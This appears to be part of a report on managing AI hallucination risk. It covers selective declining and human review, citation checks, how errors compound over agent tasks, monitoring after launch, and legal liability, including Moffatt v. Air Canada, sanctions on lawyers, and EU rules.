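Letting the assistant decline questions helps if its errors are concentrated in those it can recognise as difficult. Suppose it passes 10% of questions to staff, at $3 each, and this removes half of its errors. The retailer pays $30,000 and avoids $50,000 of loss. If the assistant were no more likely to get the declined questions wrong than the rest, the retailer would avoid only $10,000.

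A program can easily look up whether a cited case exists. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that of 3,609 errors in court filings, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. The lookup could catch most of the invented cases. A program with the full text of each judgment could also catch many false quotations by searching for the words. Catching misdescriptions requires a reader who understands the cases, and these errors will make up a growing share of those that remain as firms automate the easier checks.

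Human review is the most expensive control, so it makes sense to focus it on the answers most likely to be wrong. In the retail example, suppose a detector flags the riskiest 20% of answers and these contain 70% of the errors. Reviewing only those answers costs $10,000. If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, 880 errors remain and cost $44,000. The total is $54,000, compared with $70,000 for full review and $100,000 for none. If the detector flagged answers at random, the total would be $94,000. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do roughly this. A judge model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the responses with low scores. The team also checks a random sample of those with high scores, in case the judge model gave high scores to wrong answers.

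#### Tasks with several steps

An agent's errors can add up over a task. If each of ten steps is 98% reliable and the steps fail independently, all ten succeed about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A 2% error rate that is tolerable for a single answer would therefore cause nearly one task in five to fail. For the whole task to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

Failures at different steps of a task are often not independent. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 2% failure rate. If the same 2% of tasks fail at every step, perhaps because they involve an unreadable contract, the other 98% succeed. In the worst case, where no two failures fall on the same task, 80% succeed. A company should therefore measure the success rate of complete tasks instead of multiplying the rates for single steps.

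Checks between steps help a lot. If checks catch and correct 80% of failures, each step's reliability rises from 98% to 99.6%, and all ten steps succeed about 96% of the time. This is a good reason for the short runs that Pan and colleagues observed. Checks are most useful just before an irreversible action. A mistake in a draft email, for example, does little harm until the agent sends it.

### Monitoring after launch

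The test measures the error rate on the day someone runs it, and that rate can change when the developer updates the model, a policy changes, or customers start asking about something new. Pan and colleagues report that new model versions can break a working agent, and that one team therefore kept old models running alongside new ones.

Complaints miss errors that nobody notices, and they can arrive late. In the insurance case, a mistake might be discovered only after an insurer lost money or a patient's approval was delayed. The retailer should therefore keep checking a random sample of answers rather than rely on complaints. If it checks 500 a month and the error rate is still 2%, it should find about ten errors. If it raises an alarm at 17 or more errors, it would get a false alarm in about 3% of months and have a nearly 80% chance of catching a doubled error rate in the first month.

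Someone needs the authority to act on the alarm, for instance by switching the assistant to full review or turning it off for one subject. It is best to agree on this before launch, when nobody depends on the savings yet.

### Who is liable, and for what accuracy

The organisation that uses the model usually bears the first loss from its errors. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. In February 2024, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88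 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Many articles about hallucination cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but the chatbot conversation in that case predates ChatGPT, and the decision does not establish that the chatbot used a language model. The decision also comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts need not follow it, though they are likely to find its reasoning persuasive. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that a customer has no reason to check one page against another, so a link to the correct policy did not protect the airline. A company's ability to recover its losses from the model's developer depends on their contract, and standard terms usually do not guarantee accuracy.

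Professionals remain responsible for checking what their software produces. US lawyers, for example, are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, however they produced it, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Vaquill traces this responsibility to Rule 11 of the federal court rules and to a 2024 American Bar Association opinion, under which the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit appeals court warned that the risk of error remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. According to UNC Law Library, one US state amended its court rules this year to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited.

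Honesty after an error can reduce the penalty. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A plan for correcting errors quickly is therefore one of the cheaper controls.

In the European Union, data protection law has required organisations since 2018 to keep personal data accurate, which can include what a chatbot states about a real person. The EU's AI Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into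 Force*, 2026). An ordinary shopping assistant is not normally high-risk, so the Act's accuracy duty would not cover it.

A new EU directive on product liability, which will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective system, but not for a purely financial loss such as Moffatt's. None of these rules sets a maximum hallucination rate. "Appropriate" accuracy and "reasonable care" depend on the use, so an organisation that has recorded its cost estimate, its limit and its test results will find it much easier to defend its decision than one that relied on a vendor's benchmark score.
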